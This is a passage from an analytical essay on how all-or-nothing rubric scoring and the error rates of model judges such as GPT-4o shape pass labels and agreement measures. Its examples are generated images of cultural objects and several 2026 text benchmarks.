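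Pass rates from rubrics of different lengths aren't comparable. If an image has an independent 90% chance of meeting each criterion, it passes a five-criterion rubric 59% of the time and a ten-criterion rubric 35% of the time. A criterion that only repeats another doesn't lower the pass rate, because it adds no new way to fail.

A pass rate can't be reliably corrected for the number of criteria by working backwards to a typical rate per criterion. Under the product rule, the correction is to take the $n$th root of the pass rate. For the saree, with a 12% pass rate and five criteria, this gives 65%, not far from the true average of 59%. For the Mridangam, with a 10% pass rate and nine criteria, it gives 77%, but the true average is 27%. The correction would rank the drums above the sarees, though the generators drew the drums far worse. It fails because the Mridangam's misses cluster so heavily,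 which the pass rate alone doesn't show.

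## How do mistakes on single criteria carry through to the label?

The last section treated the scorers' answers on each criterion as correct, but both people and models get some criteria wrong when they apply a rubric. Under an all-or-nothing rule, one wrong answer can fail a perfect image, pass a faulty one or change nothing, depending on how the image does on the other criteria.

### Correct images fail, faulty images pass

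A judge can make two kinds of mistake on a criterion: it can fail to recognise that an image meets the criterion, or it can overlook a violation. Let $s$ be the probability that the judge answers yes when the image meets the criterion, and $f$ the probability that it answers yes when the image doesn't. Suppose that both are the same for every criterion and that mistakes are independent. A fully correct image passes only if the judge answers yes to all $n$ criteria:

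$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct}) = s^n$$

A judge that recognises 95% of met criteria ($s = 0.95$) passes a correct image only 77% of the time with five criteria and 60% of the time with ten. Some current rubrics are longer. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests AI agents on questions about spreadsheets, using rubrics of 3 to 30 criteria, about 11 on average, and an answer must meet them all. With the same $s$, a judge would pass a flawless answer 57% of the time with 11 criteria and 21% of the time with 30. To pass it nine times in ten, the judge would have to recognise about 99% of met criteria with 11 criteria and 99.6% with 30.

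For an image with $m$ violations to pass, the judge has to overlook every violation and also recognise everything that is right:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid m \text{ violations}) = f^m \times s^{\,n-m}$$

The table gives results for a seven-criterion rubric with $s = 0.95$ and two judges, one that overlooks 30% of violations and one that overlooks 90%.

| Violations in the image | Passes if the judge overlooks 30% | Passes if the judge overlooks 90% |
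|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 22% | 66% |
| 2 | 7% | 63% |
| 3 | 2% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 56% |

With the more careful judge, each further violation cuts the chance of a wrongful pass by about two thirds. If a batch of faulty images had equal numbers with one, two, three and four violations, the images with one violation would make up about 70% of the wrongful passes. The careless judge passes an image with four violations almost as often as it passes a correct image.

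### How well the formula fits a real judge

In the study of cultural objects, Johnson and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers on every criterion with the human scorer's, which they treated as correct. For each criterion, they report how often GPT-4o answered yes on images that met it. Multiplying these rates across a rubric gives the predicted pass rate for images that meet every criterion.

| Object | Correct images | Lowest recognition rate | Predicted pass rate | Actual pass rate |
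|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 20 | 85% | 65% | 84% |
| Braille notetaker | 4 | 62% | 16% | 65% |
| Pallanguzhi | 9 | 27% | 16% | 22% |
| Mridangam | 5 | 77% | 51% | 76% |
| Kasavu saree | 6 | 82% | 54% | 87% |

There is no row for the Chundan Vallam because none of the boats was correct.

For all five objects, GPT-4o passed more correct images than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that its mistakes weren't independent. It judged every criterion and gave the overall verdict in a single reply, so one impression of the picture could influence every answer. When it wrongly judges several criteria unmet in the same image, only that image fails, so more of the other correct images pass.

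Clustering can't be the whole explanation, though. Even if all the mistakes fell on the same images, the pass rate couldn't exceed the lowest recognition rate, and for the notetaker and the saree it does. The recognition rates are averages over every image that meets a criterion, including images with other faults. GPT-4o recognised an acceptable keyboard in 62% of its answers on notetakers that had one. But it passed the four fully correct notetakers in 65% of its answers, so it must have recognised the keyboard at least that often on those four, assuming it followed its instructions for the overall verdict. It seems to recognise a correct part more easily when the rest of the object is correct too.

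The Pallanguzhi board gives a cleaner test. The nine boards with the right playing pieces were the same nine that passed, so GPT-4o's 27% recognition rate for the pieces was measured only on fully correct boards. Over its five runs, the percentages correspond to 12 yes answers on the pieces out of 45, and 10 of those 12 led to a pass. Multiplying the other seven recognition rates gives 58%, which would predict about seven passes from the 12. Almost all the wrong fail labels came from GPT-4o's mistakes on the pieces.

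There are very few correct images. The notetaker group has only four, so each one is a quarter of the group, and running the judge five times on the same four adds no new images. The size of the gap means much only for the canes, which have 20 correct images.

### Most of the judge's passes were wrong

GPT-4o passed about 69% of the correct images and only 14% of the faulty ones. But the human scorers had failed 256 of the 300 images, so even at that low error rate, about 37 of the 67 or so images GPT-4o passed in an average run were faulty. If someone had used this judge to select appropriate pictures, more than half of the selection would have been inappropriate.

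The share of passes that are right depends on the batch as well as the judge. If the same judge, with the same two error rates, scored a batch in which half the images were correct, about 83% of its passes would be right. Its error rates would probably change, however, because they depend on how many faults each image has.

### Mistakes that the label hides

GPT-4o was much worse at judging single criteria than its final labels suggest. It agreed with the human scorer on more than 80% of images for 44% of the 48 criteria, and on fewer than half of the images for 10% of them. Agreement was high on plainly visible features, such as whether a cane has white sections (98%), but low on shapes and arrangements, such as valid braille cells (39%) and the stern of the boat (43%), and on materials, such as the skin of a drum's head (46%).

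Even high agreement can be misleading. GPT-4o agreed with the human on 84% of boards about whether the pits were big enough for several pieces, but it answered yes for every board. The 84% is therefore just the share of boards that the human said met the criterion, and a judge could have scored the same without looking at the pictures.

The judge, GPT-4o, usually erred by passing images that violated a criterion. On 30 of the 45 criteria with violations in the batch, it caught fewer than half of the violations, and on six of those it caught none. It caught 11% of the deformed canes. It called the braille valid in 66% of the notetaker pictures, while the human scorer found valid braille in 10%. It was better at recognising images that met a criterion: on 39 of all 48 criteria, it recognised at least 80% of them.

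Most of the faulty images still failed, even though the judge overlooked many violations, because most had several faults and the judge needed to catch only one. On the Pallanguzhi boards, GPT-4o caught at most 26% of the violations on each of seven criteria, but 83% on the eighth, the playing pieces. Every faulty board had the wrong pieces, so GPT-4o failed 90% of the faulty boards, most of them on that criterion.

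The pass-fail label hides even larger mistakes on the Mridangam. On average, GPT-4o judged that a drum met about 59% of the criteria, while the human scorer judged that it met 27%, a difference of nearly three criteria out of nine. Their pass rates were 21% and 10%. Someone comparing only the pass rates would see a gap of 11 percentage points and might attribute it to a slightly generous judge. But if they used GPT-4o's fraction of criteria met to measure a generator's progress, they would overestimate that fraction for the drums by more than a factor of two.

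Mistakes in opposite directions can also partly cancel in the pass rate. GPT-4o accepted the stern on 59% of the boats, although only one boat in 50 had the right one. It was too strict about the bow, which must be plain, and accepted 24% of bows when the human accepted 46%. Since a boat needed an accepted bow to pass, the pass rate could not exceed 24%. It was 17%, and all of those passes were wrong. Even when two rates match exactly, the scorers may disagree about individual cases. GPT-4o and the human scorer each found the right playing pieces on 18% of the boards, but often on different boards.

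These hidden mistakes matter more as image generators improve. All six of GPT Image-1's failed notetakers had invalid braille, a fault that GPT-4o overlooked 65% of the time. If a newer generator got everything else right, GPT-4o could pass many of its notetakers with invalid braille. GPT-4o's accuracy on crude images, where it had several chances to catch a fault, would be a poor guide to its accuracy on good ones.

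### When two people apply the same rubric

The human answers also depend on who is scoring. Johnson and colleagues compared each object's original scorer with the colleague who hadn't attended the workshops, both on each criterion and on the final label. For the saree, the two agreed on whether the garment was free of heavy embellishment in only 58% of images, but their final labels agreed in 94%. The workshop participants had accepted a decorated gold border, and the person who wrote the rubric remembered this, while the colleague took the criterion to forbid any embellishment.

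For 88% of the guide cane images, the two agreed on the criterion about white sections, which the colleague took to require at least two such sections. That is much higher than 58%, but they agreed on the final label for only 64% of the images.

If two people disagree about one criterion and agree about the rest, their labels differ only when the image meets all the other criteria. The two scorers disagreed about embellishment on 21 of the 50 sarees but gave different labels to three. Only six sarees had passed, so a stricter reading of embellishment could turn at most six passes into fails.

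Twenty canes had passed, so there were more labels for a stricter reading to change. Disagreements over different criteria can also add up. If $d_i$ is the share of images on which two people disagree about criterion $i$, and $D$ is the share on which their labels differ, then

$$0 \;\leq\; D \;\leq\; d_1 + d_2 + \cdots + d_n$$

The upper limit holds because two people's labels can differ only if they disagree about at least one criterion. The rate of label disagreement reaches the limit when every disagreement about a criterion falls on a different image and decides that image's label. For the canes, $D$ is 36%. White sections can account for at most 12 points of this, which leaves 24 points for the other six criteria, an average of four each. Two people could therefore agree about each of those six criteria on 96% of images and still label more than a third of the canes differently.

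All-or-nothing scoring hides disagreement when most images fail for other reasons and magnifies it when many images are nearly right. The extremes in this study fit that pattern. The canes had the highest pass rate and the lowest agreement between the two scorers. The boats all failed, and the scorers' labels agreed on every one, but that agreement is little evidence that they read the boat criteria in the same way.

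Clearer wording would settle some of these cases. For example, "at least one white section" would have removed the misunderstanding about canes. Other cases, such as whether a cane's pattern is too decorative, depend on judgements from the workshops that a short criterion doesn't convey. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving scorers example images and notes on borderline cases. They also expect that wording people apply consistently would help a model judge.

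### Recent evidence from text

GPT-4o is an old model, and pictures of unfamiliar objects are a hard test. The 2026 studies of text give a better idea of how newer models perform, though here too the accuracy on single criteria doesn't determine the accuracy of the label.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) scores AI agents on everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Tasks have a median of 7.5 criteria, and an attempt must meet all of them to pass. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, judges whether each criterion is met. People who couldn't see its verdicts checked a sample of 278 decisions on single criteria and agreed with the model on 89.9% of them. The model wrongly failed 16 of the 202 criteria that people considered met and wrongly passed 12 of the 76 that they considered unmet.

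If the judge recognises 92% of met criteria (186 of 202 in the sample), the formula implies that a flawless attempt would pass only a little over half the time. But the sample contains an unusually large share of failing verdicts, which exaggerates how often the judge wrongly fails a met criterion. Fails make up 29% of the sample, but only 6% of verdicts on safety criteria in the whole benchmark. If one verdict in ten across the benchmark were a fail, the same human checks would imply a recognition rate of about 98%, and a flawless attempt would pass about 84% of the time. The label is therefore much less certain than the figure of 89.9% suggests.

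Koc and colleagues say the check doesn't establish how accurately the judge grades whole tasks, because they had no human verdicts on complete attempts. They did test the judge's consistency by having it grade 40 unchanged attempts repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail.

Model judges also disagree with each other. In *Autorubric*, a paper on software for rubric scoring, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge three AI research systems' answers to 65 questions. The rubrics contain 931 criteria, about 14 per question. The two judges gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.53, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed on 27.9% of criteria that call for critical analysis, about twice the rate for criteria about listing items or going into depth (14–15%).

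This study used weighted partial credit. Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order, but Gemini 3 Flash scored every system 4 to 15 percentage points higher than the other judge did. Under an all-or-nothing rule with 14 criteria, most answers would probably fail with either judge. The judges' labels might then agree more often than their verdicts on single criteria, as happened with the saree labels.

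Some of the disagreement lies in the criteria themselves, since people disagree about them too, much more in some subjects than in others. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, two human reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.82. The model judge's kappa with each reviewer was lower, at 0.69 and 0.64, and its main mistake was to mark criteria as met when the reviewers hadn't. In *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests operational planning, four human planners had an average kappa of only 0.43 with each other, while the model judge reached 0.54 with their majority. A majority smooths out individual quirks, so it is easier to agree with than a single person, and the higher kappa doesn't show that the model is a better judge than the planners.

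Rewording criteria until the judges agree with each other may not make them agree more with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used five model judges to find the most contested parts of several rubrics, then had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite those parts without seeing any human ratings. On a set of news summaries, this raised agreement between the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two judges, while rewriting other parts of the rubric had almost no effect. But the judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On criteria for medical conversations, where the judges' alpha started at only 0.375, rewriting didn't detectably improve agreement between the judges either. These results show that agreement between models is a poor substitute for checking against people, but they don't rule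 out the approach suggested for the cultural objects, which would use people's own explanations of what they meant.

### Reducing the damage

A common remedy is to ask several judges and take the majority answer on each criterion. If three independent judges each recognise a met criterion with probability $s = 0.95$, the majority answer is correct with probability $3s^2 - 2s^3$, or 99.3%. A correct image with ten criteria would then pass 93% of the time, compared with 60% for a single judge. The vote has to come before the criteria are combined, because a majority vote on the judges' final labels would raise the pass rate only to 65%.

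These gains depend on the judges making different mistakes. GPT-4o missed badly shaped or unevenly spaced pits in all five runs on every board that had them, so voting among those runs could not have corrected the error. On a set of chatbot conversations, Rao and Callison-Burch found that voting among repeated runs raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points and lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller OpenAI model. A panel of three different models did worse than its best member. Most of the criteria in that test used graded scales, and each set-up ran only once, so the results for yes-or-no criteria could differ.

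Their software asks about each criterion in a separate request to keep one impression from influencing all the answers. This should make each answer more trustworthy, but it could also make the mistakes more independent. More correct images would then fail under an all-or-nothing rule, unless the judge's recognition rate also improved.

Another approach is to give less weight to answers the judge is unsure about. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, do this with conformal calibration, a statistical technique that compares a new case with past cases whose correct answers are known. It works in four steps:

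1. The judge answers each criterion six times, with the question worded differently each time but keeping the same meaning. The share of yes answers is $\hat{v}$, and the majority decides the verdict.
2. The researchers do the same for about 2,000 criterion judgements with known answers. For each, they record the distance between $\hat{v}$ and the correct answer, 1 or 0. A confident, correct judgement has a distance near 0.
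3. For a new judgement, they measure the distance between $\hat{v}$ and the judge's own verdict.
4. The weight is roughly the share of past judgements whose distance was at least as large. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

If all six answers are yes, the distance is 0. Every past judgement had a distance of at least 0, so the raw weight is 1. If five of the six are yes, the distance is one sixth. If 600 of the 2,000 past judgements had a distance of at least one sixth, the raw weight would be about 0.3.

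If new cases resemble past ones, the method guarantees that, for any threshold $\alpha$, the probability that a verdict is correct and has a raw weight of $\alpha$ or less is at most $\alpha$. It doesn't guarantee that wrong verdicts get low weights. If a judge gives the same wrong verdict for all six wordings, that verdict gets full weight.

The researchers tested the weights by measuring how often people preferred the higher-scoring of two texts. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, replacing equal weights with the new ones raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.2% on one benchmark and from 63.3% to 69.8% on another. The new weights did better than equal weights with all three main judges on all five benchmarks. The quality of the rubric mattered far more. When a model rather than people wrote the criteria for the first benchmark, accuracy fell to 50.1% with equal weights and 51.5% with the new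 ones.

This method is for scores that add up. Under an all-or-nothing rule, one "no" fails the image however unsure the judge was. Dropping the uncertain criteria would avoid that, but it would also change the definition of a passing image. It would be safer to use the judge's uncertainty to choose which images a person should check, picking those whose label would change if an uncertain answer changed. For example, if the judge is confident, and right, that a cane has a curved handle, and that alone fails the image, then its doubts about the tip can't affect the label.

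## Does the label match people's own verdicts?

Two scorers can apply a rubric identically and still produce labels that the community behind the rubric would reject, so agreement between scorers isn't enough to detect the problem. Researchers also have to compare the labels with whole-image verdicts, which are people's judgements of a picture made without going through a list of criteria.

Johnson and colleagues compared the label with participants' own verdicts on 84 workshop images. They chose the all-or-nothing rule partly so that the label could be compared directly with those verdicts, and both are recorded as 0 or 1. But the label and the verdict measure different things, and most of the images on which they agree failed on both.

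### The questions behind the verdicts

In the UK workshops, the imagined media company supplied pictures for slide decks. Participants first said whether the company could show a picture or should never show it. The facilitator then asked separately whether the picture depicted the object correctly. The script included a follow-up question about why a picture might be "OK to show, even if it is incorrect", so the researchers expected some pictures to be wrong but acceptable. At the end, participants listed the most important things a correct picture must show, and the researchers drew on these lists for the rubric. The rubric is therefore closer to the question about correctness, but the researchers compared its labels with participants' answers about whether the company could show the picture.

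The word "never" also makes it easy for a picture to pass, because someone who thinks the handle of a cane looks slightly wrong may still hesitate to say that a company should never show the picture.

In the Indian workshops, participants imagined the pictures being used in a tourism advertisement, and they could also answer "needs improvement". The researchers included this middle answer partly for pictures that participants were unsure about, so it could mean either that something needed fixing or that the participant was unsure. The Indian pictures also tended to show the object in a detailed scene, such as boats racing on a river, and participants often commented on the scene. In the UK, the facilitator asked participants to ignore the scene. If a rubric covers only the object, it can't capture objections to the scene around it.

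The researchers turned these answers into one binary label per picture. The UK answers were already binary, and for the Indian answers they counted "cannot be shown" as 0 and the other two options as 1. They then took the majority and labelled ties inappropriate. The table shows the resulting labels for hypothetical ratings from four people, and what the labels would be if "needs improvement" counted as 0 instead.

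| Ratings | Majority label as published | Majority label if "needs improvement" counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 can be shown, 1 needs improvement | 1 | 1 |
| 1 can be shown, 2 need improvement, 1 cannot be shown | 1 | 0 |
| 4 need improvement | 1 | 0 |
| 2 can be shown, 2 cannot be shown | 0 (tie) | 0 (tie) |

In the third row, nobody said that the company could show the picture as it was, yet it counts as unanimously appropriate.

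Three of the four Indian groups had four members, so ties were possible. A tie did not count as appropriate, which makes the majority label stricter and brings it closer to a strict rubric. If ties had counted as appropriate, the majority might have passed more pictures that the rubric failed.

### Thirteen mismatches

The researchers applied each rubric to the workshop images by hand. For each object, they report how often the rubric's label matched the majority verdict and what share of images passed under each. Agreement ranged from 81% to 90%, which they describe as close alignment.

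The published rates are enough to work out how many mismatches went each way. For the saree, there were 16 images and 81% agreement, which means 13 matches and 3 mismatches. The majority passed 8 images and the rubric passed 5. Let $a$ be the number that only the majority passed and $b$ the number that only the rubric passed. Then

$$a + b = 3, \qquad a - b = 8 - 5 = 3$$

so $a = 3$ and $b = 0$. All three mismatches were sarees that the majority accepted and the rubric failed. The same calculation for the other objects gives these counts:

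| Object | Images | Majority passed | Rubric passed | Both passed | Only majority passed | Only rubric passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 10 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Braille notetaker | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pallanguzhi | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mridangam | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Kasavu saree | 16 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Chundan Vallam | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **All** | **84** | **24** | **15** | **13** | **11** | **2** |

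The rubric's label matched the majority verdict on 71 of the 84 images (85%), but 58 of those matches were images that both rejected. The rubric passed only 13 of the 24 images that the majority accepted. When it did pass an image, the majority usually agreed, accepting 13 of the 15.

A pass on these rubrics was therefore a fairly good sign that participants would accept a workshop picture, while a fail was weaker evidence that they would reject it. The majority accepted 11 of the 69 pictures that failed, about one in six.

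The rubrics passed 44 of the 300 newer images, or 15%. If participants' verdicts were related to the labels as they were in the workshops, a majority of participants would have accepted about a quarter of the 300. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the workshop images for variety and most came from two older generators. Still, it suggests that "15% appropriate" may understate how many of the images people would be willing to see shown.

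### How much of the gap comes from "needs improvement"?

The majority passed 11 pictures that failed the rubrics. Ten of these were among the 19 that the majority passed in the Indian workshops, where "needs improvement" counted as a pass. The other was among the five that the majority passed in the UK, where there was no middle answer. We would expect this pattern if counting "needs improvement" as a pass caused most of the mismatches.

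The sample is too small to settle it, though. If the 11 mismatches were spread at random among the 24 accepted pictures, the five UK pictures would include at most one mismatch about 22% of the time. The workshops also differed in other ways, including the objects, the imagined use and whether people were judging the scene.

Counting "needs improvement" as a fail wouldn't necessarily raise agreement either. It could turn some of the ten Indian mismatches into matches, but it could also create new mismatches. The majority and the rubric both passed nine Indian pictures, and some of those may have had a passing majority only because "needs improvement" counted as a pass. Johnson and colleagues didn't publish how many ratings of each kind a picture received, so this lenient conversion could explain all ten mismatches or none.

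It can't explain the notetaker that UK participants accepted but the rubric failed. It also can't explain the cane and the Pallanguzhi board, the two pictures that the rubric passed but no majority accepted. Participants may have objected to something in those two that no criterion covered, or the vote may have been tied.

### The same verdicts shaped the rubrics

The 84 images don't provide an independent test. The researchers wrote the rubrics from what participants had said about these same images, so we would expect some agreement. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they would ideally have used new images and new judgements.

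The people who applied the rubrics had also led the workshops. Remembering what participants had said about a picture may have biased their scores towards the verdicts they were supposed to be checking.

Both advantages should raise agreement, so the high agreement is weak evidence that the rubrics would match people's verdicts on new pictures. The mismatches are harder to dismiss, because the rubrics failed 11 of the 24 accepted pictures even with these advantages.

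The 300 newer images could have provided a better test, but no workshop participants judged them. The researchers compared only different ways of applying the rubrics to those images, by a person or by GPT-4o.

### Agreement when passes are rare

High percentage agreement is easy to get when most pictures fail. Someone who rejected all 84 workshop images without looking at them would have agreed with the majority on 60 of them (71%). The rubrics' 85% is only 14 percentage points better.

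Cohen's kappa, the measure of chance-corrected agreement, allows for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each of them says yes. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The numerator is the judges' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the largest possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa below 0 means the judges agreed less often than they would by chance.

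For the workshop sarees, the majority passed 8 of 16 and the rubric passed 5 of 16. By chance, both would say yes with probability 0.5 × 0.3125, and both would say no with probability 0.5 × 0.6875. These add up to $p_e = 0.5$. The observed agreement was 13/16, or 0.8125, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.8125 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} \approx 0.63$$

The Mridangam has higher raw agreement, 88%, but a kappa of 0. Its rubric failed all 16 drums, and the majority rejected 14 of them. Because the rubric failed every drum, the agreement expected by chance is also 14/16, and kappa counts only agreement beyond chance. The label did not separate the two drums that people accepted from the 14 they rejected.

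The same calculation from the published rates gives a kappa of 0.74 for both the cane and the notetaker, 0.54 for the Pallanguzhi board and 0.33 for the Chundan Vallam. For all 84 images together, kappa is 0.57.

With so few images, a single one can change these values a lot. If the rubric had passed one of the two drums that people accepted, agreement on the Mridangam would have risen from 14 to 15 out of 16, and kappa from 0 to 0.64. The kappa of 0 is a good reason to distrust the 88% agreement, but it doesn't prove that the rubric is worthless.

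### A judge that fails every picture

The same problem affects the comparison between GPT-4o and the researchers on the 300 newer images. Johnson and colleagues report that GPT-4o's final labels agreed with the researchers' on 78% to 88% of images, depending on the object. The table compares these rates with those of an imaginary judge that fails every image. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, which are rounded, so the kappas are approximate.

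| Object | Researcher's pass rate | GPT-4o's agreement | Agreement if every picture fails | GPT-4o's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% | 0.27 |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 78% | 82% | 0.14 |
| Mridangam | 10% | 84% | 90% | 0.40 |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% | 0.57 |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 83% | 100% | 0 |

The imaginary judge, which fails every image, agrees with the researchers more often than GPT-4o does on four objects and equally often on the saree. GPT-4o does better only on the canes. Over all 300 images, GPT-4o agreed with the researchers on about 83%, and the imaginary judge would have agreed on 85%.

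A judge that fails every picture is useless because it never finds an appropriate one. GPT-4o found about 69% of the appropriate pictures. Percentage agreement is a poor way to choose a judge for this task because it would rank the useless judge higher.

Kappa is a better measure, but it depends on how common passes are as well as on how good the judge is. Take a judge that passes 69% of correct pictures and 14% of faulty ones, which were GPT-4o's rates over the whole set. Its kappa is 0.55 if half the pictures in a batch are correct, but 0.26 if only 5% are. GPT-4o's kappa is therefore higher on canes than on notetakers partly because more of the canes are correct. It is safer to report both error rates (correct pictures failed and faulty ones passed) alongside kappa.

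Kappa is undefined when both scorers fail every item. The two human scorers both failed all 50 boats, so their observed agreement and chance agreement are both 1, and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

All these figures treat the researcher's label as the right answer. But in the workshops, participants accepted four boats, while the rubric passed one. People from Kerala might also have accepted some of the boats that GPT-4o passed but the rubric failed. Nobody asked them about those boats, so GPT-4o's agreement with workshop participants could be higher or lower than its agreement with the researcher's label.

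### How people weigh the parts of a picture

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a single fault is enough to fail a picture. People accepted 11 pictures that failed under the rubrics, which suggests that they didn't always judge this way, though the evidence is weaker because their answers were converted leniently.

Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, looked at how separate qualities relate to an overall judgement. They made pairs of pictures from the same prompts with a range of freely available image generators. More than 40 AI researchers rated about 30 pairs each. For every pair, the rater said on a five-point scale which picture was better overall, and also which was better on each of six attributes:

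- aesthetic quality;
- freedom from artifacts, such as stray sparkles or unfinished patches;
- anatomy and object shape;
- composition, meaning the right number and placement of things;
- presence of the objects named in the prompt;
- style and colour.

Raters could mark an attribute as not relevant. Each rater gave all seven answers about a pair, so the researchers could measure how closely the answers on each attribute matched the overall preference.

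Five of the six attributes correlated strongly with overall preference, and aesthetic quality was among the strongest. The exception was the presence of the requested objects, which the researchers suggest may be relatively unimportant to people's preferences.

That would be a problem for rubrics, which often check whether the right things are in the picture. But the correlation could also be low because both pictures in most pairs contained the requested objects. A requirement can be essential and still have almost no correlation with people's choices when nearly every picture meets it. For example, participants considered white sections essential to a guide cane, but all 50 generated canes had them, so that criterion couldn't explain why people might prefer one of those canes to another.

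The correlations also don't show that people build an overall verdict from separate judgements. Someone who already likes a picture may rate its style and anatomy more generously. Choosing the better of two pictures is also different from deciding whether either is acceptable, since both might contain errors that would offend the people they depict.

The raters' background seems to have mattered less. Parthasarathy and colleagues compared some of their ratings with those of college students and found correlations between 0.75 and 0.88 across the categories. But neither group was judging pictures of its own culture, and expertise in one's own culture was the reason for holding the workshops.

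The study also asked AI models to judge the same pairs. GPT-4o's overall preferences had a correlation of 0.46 with people's, but its ratings of the separate attributes were much more weakly related to each other than people's were. The overall preferences of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were closely tied to whether the requested objects were present, unlike people's. Both models are old, but the results illustrate a general risk that a model judge can reach overall verdicts similar to people's while weighting the attributes differently.

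### An average that follows people's scores

A second study, *Human Preference-Aligned Concept Customization Benchmark via Decomposed Evaluation* by Ishikawa, Fujii and colleagues, tested whether separate judgements can be combined to predict a whole-image score. It looked at concept customisation, where a generator receives reference pictures of particular people and has to show them in new situations, such as two of them giving each other a high-five.

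The researchers split the judgement into 18 aspects, including facial similarity, clothing, body proportions and interactions between people. GPT-4o scored each aspect separately from 1 to 5. The researchers then averaged the 18 scores and converted the average to a scale of 1 to 10.

Twelve members of the researchers' laboratory gave each of 720 pictures from six generation methods a single score from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged each picture's scores and compared three ways of predicting the averages. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how well their rankings match.

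| Method | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o gives one overall score | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 18 aspects, weights fitted to people's scores | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 18 aspects, equal weights | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Splitting the judgement helped, and a plain average across the 18 aspects did best. The researchers fitted the weights on pictures from some generators and tested them on another, and they think the weights matched the peculiarities of the first group too closely. With only six generators to learn from, equal weights may be safer, so the result doesn't mean that people give all 18 aspects equal weight.

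The result also doesn't show that averaging is better than an all-or-nothing rule, because the researchers didn't test such a rule. They were predicting the average of 12 people's scores, and a graded prediction has an advantage there because a binary label can't distinguish a picture that people scored 4 from one they scored 2.

The correlation is also weaker among pictures from the same generator, where the Spearman correlation for the plain average was between 0.34 and 0.54. Part of the overall correlation comes from telling better generators from worse ones. When used to pick the best of several pictures from one generator, the score is likely to differ from people's ranking fairly often.

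A Pearson correlation of 0.78 accounts for about 61% of the variation in people's scores (0.78² ≈ 0.61). Missing aspects or a different way of combining them could explain some of the rest, so Ishikawa and colleagues go too far when they take the strong correlation as a sign that their 18 aspects are necessary and sufficient.

A high correlation can also hide the fact that one set of scores is consistently higher than the other. In one example with six pictures, the automatic score was higher than people's score for every picture. The automatic scores ranged from 3.4 to 8.3, and people's scores from 2.4 to 5.8. If a company accepted pictures that scored at least 5, four would pass on the automatic scores but only two on people's scores. A score that ranks pictures well still needs a carefully chosen cut-off before it can replace a yes-or-no verdict.

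### Averages and products

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared rules for combining judgements more directly in *GenEval 2*. Their benchmark has 800 image prompts, each made up of 3 to 10 "atoms". An atom is an object, attribute, number or relation, so "three pink pigs" contains three atoms.

Their scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks a model one question about each atom. Instead of taking a yes or a no, it uses the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. It then combines the probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ with one of two averages:

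$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{p_1 + \cdots + p_n}{n}, \qquad \text{geometric mean} = (p_1 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

The arithmetic mean is a soft version of the fraction of criteria met. The geometric mean is based on a product, like the all-or-nothing label, so a single very low probability lowers it sharply.

Suppose a prompt has five atoms. For one picture, the model gives four of them a probability of 0.95 and the fifth only 0.10. For another picture, it gives all five a probability of 0.75. The first picture probably has a fault, but its arithmetic mean is higher than the second's (0.78 against 0.75). Its geometric mean is lower (0.61 against 0.75).

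Kamath and colleagues tested these scores against human labels using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct picture scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scores would give 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. They also tested two older methods, using the same model to answer the questions.

| Method | How it reaches a score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TIFA | Share of questions with the expected answer | 91.6% |
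| VQAScore | Probability of "yes" to one question about the whole prompt | 92.4% |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | Average probability over atoms | 93.0% |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | Geometric mean of probabilities over atoms | 94.5% |

The geometric mean predicted the human labels best, but those labels were built with an all-or-nothing rule. Annotators ticked the atoms that a picture got right, and the researchers counted the picture as correct only if every atom had a tick. The geometric mean is the score most like that rule, so its close match isn't surprising. We can't tell from this result whether people who judged the pictures as a whole would also have rejected every picture with one wrong atom.

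Soft-TIFA ranks pictures well, but reading its average score as a pass rate can make a generator look much better than it is. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the geometric-mean score averaged 44.6, while people's checklists gave a pass rate of 31.0%.

### A match that faded

The same paper does contain a large set of whole-image verdicts, for an older benchmark called GenEval. That benchmark uses an object detector and other software to check whether a picture shows the right objects, colours, numbers and positions. Kamath and colleagues collected pictures from eight generators, had three people judge, yes or no, whether each picture matched its prompt, and took the majority answer.

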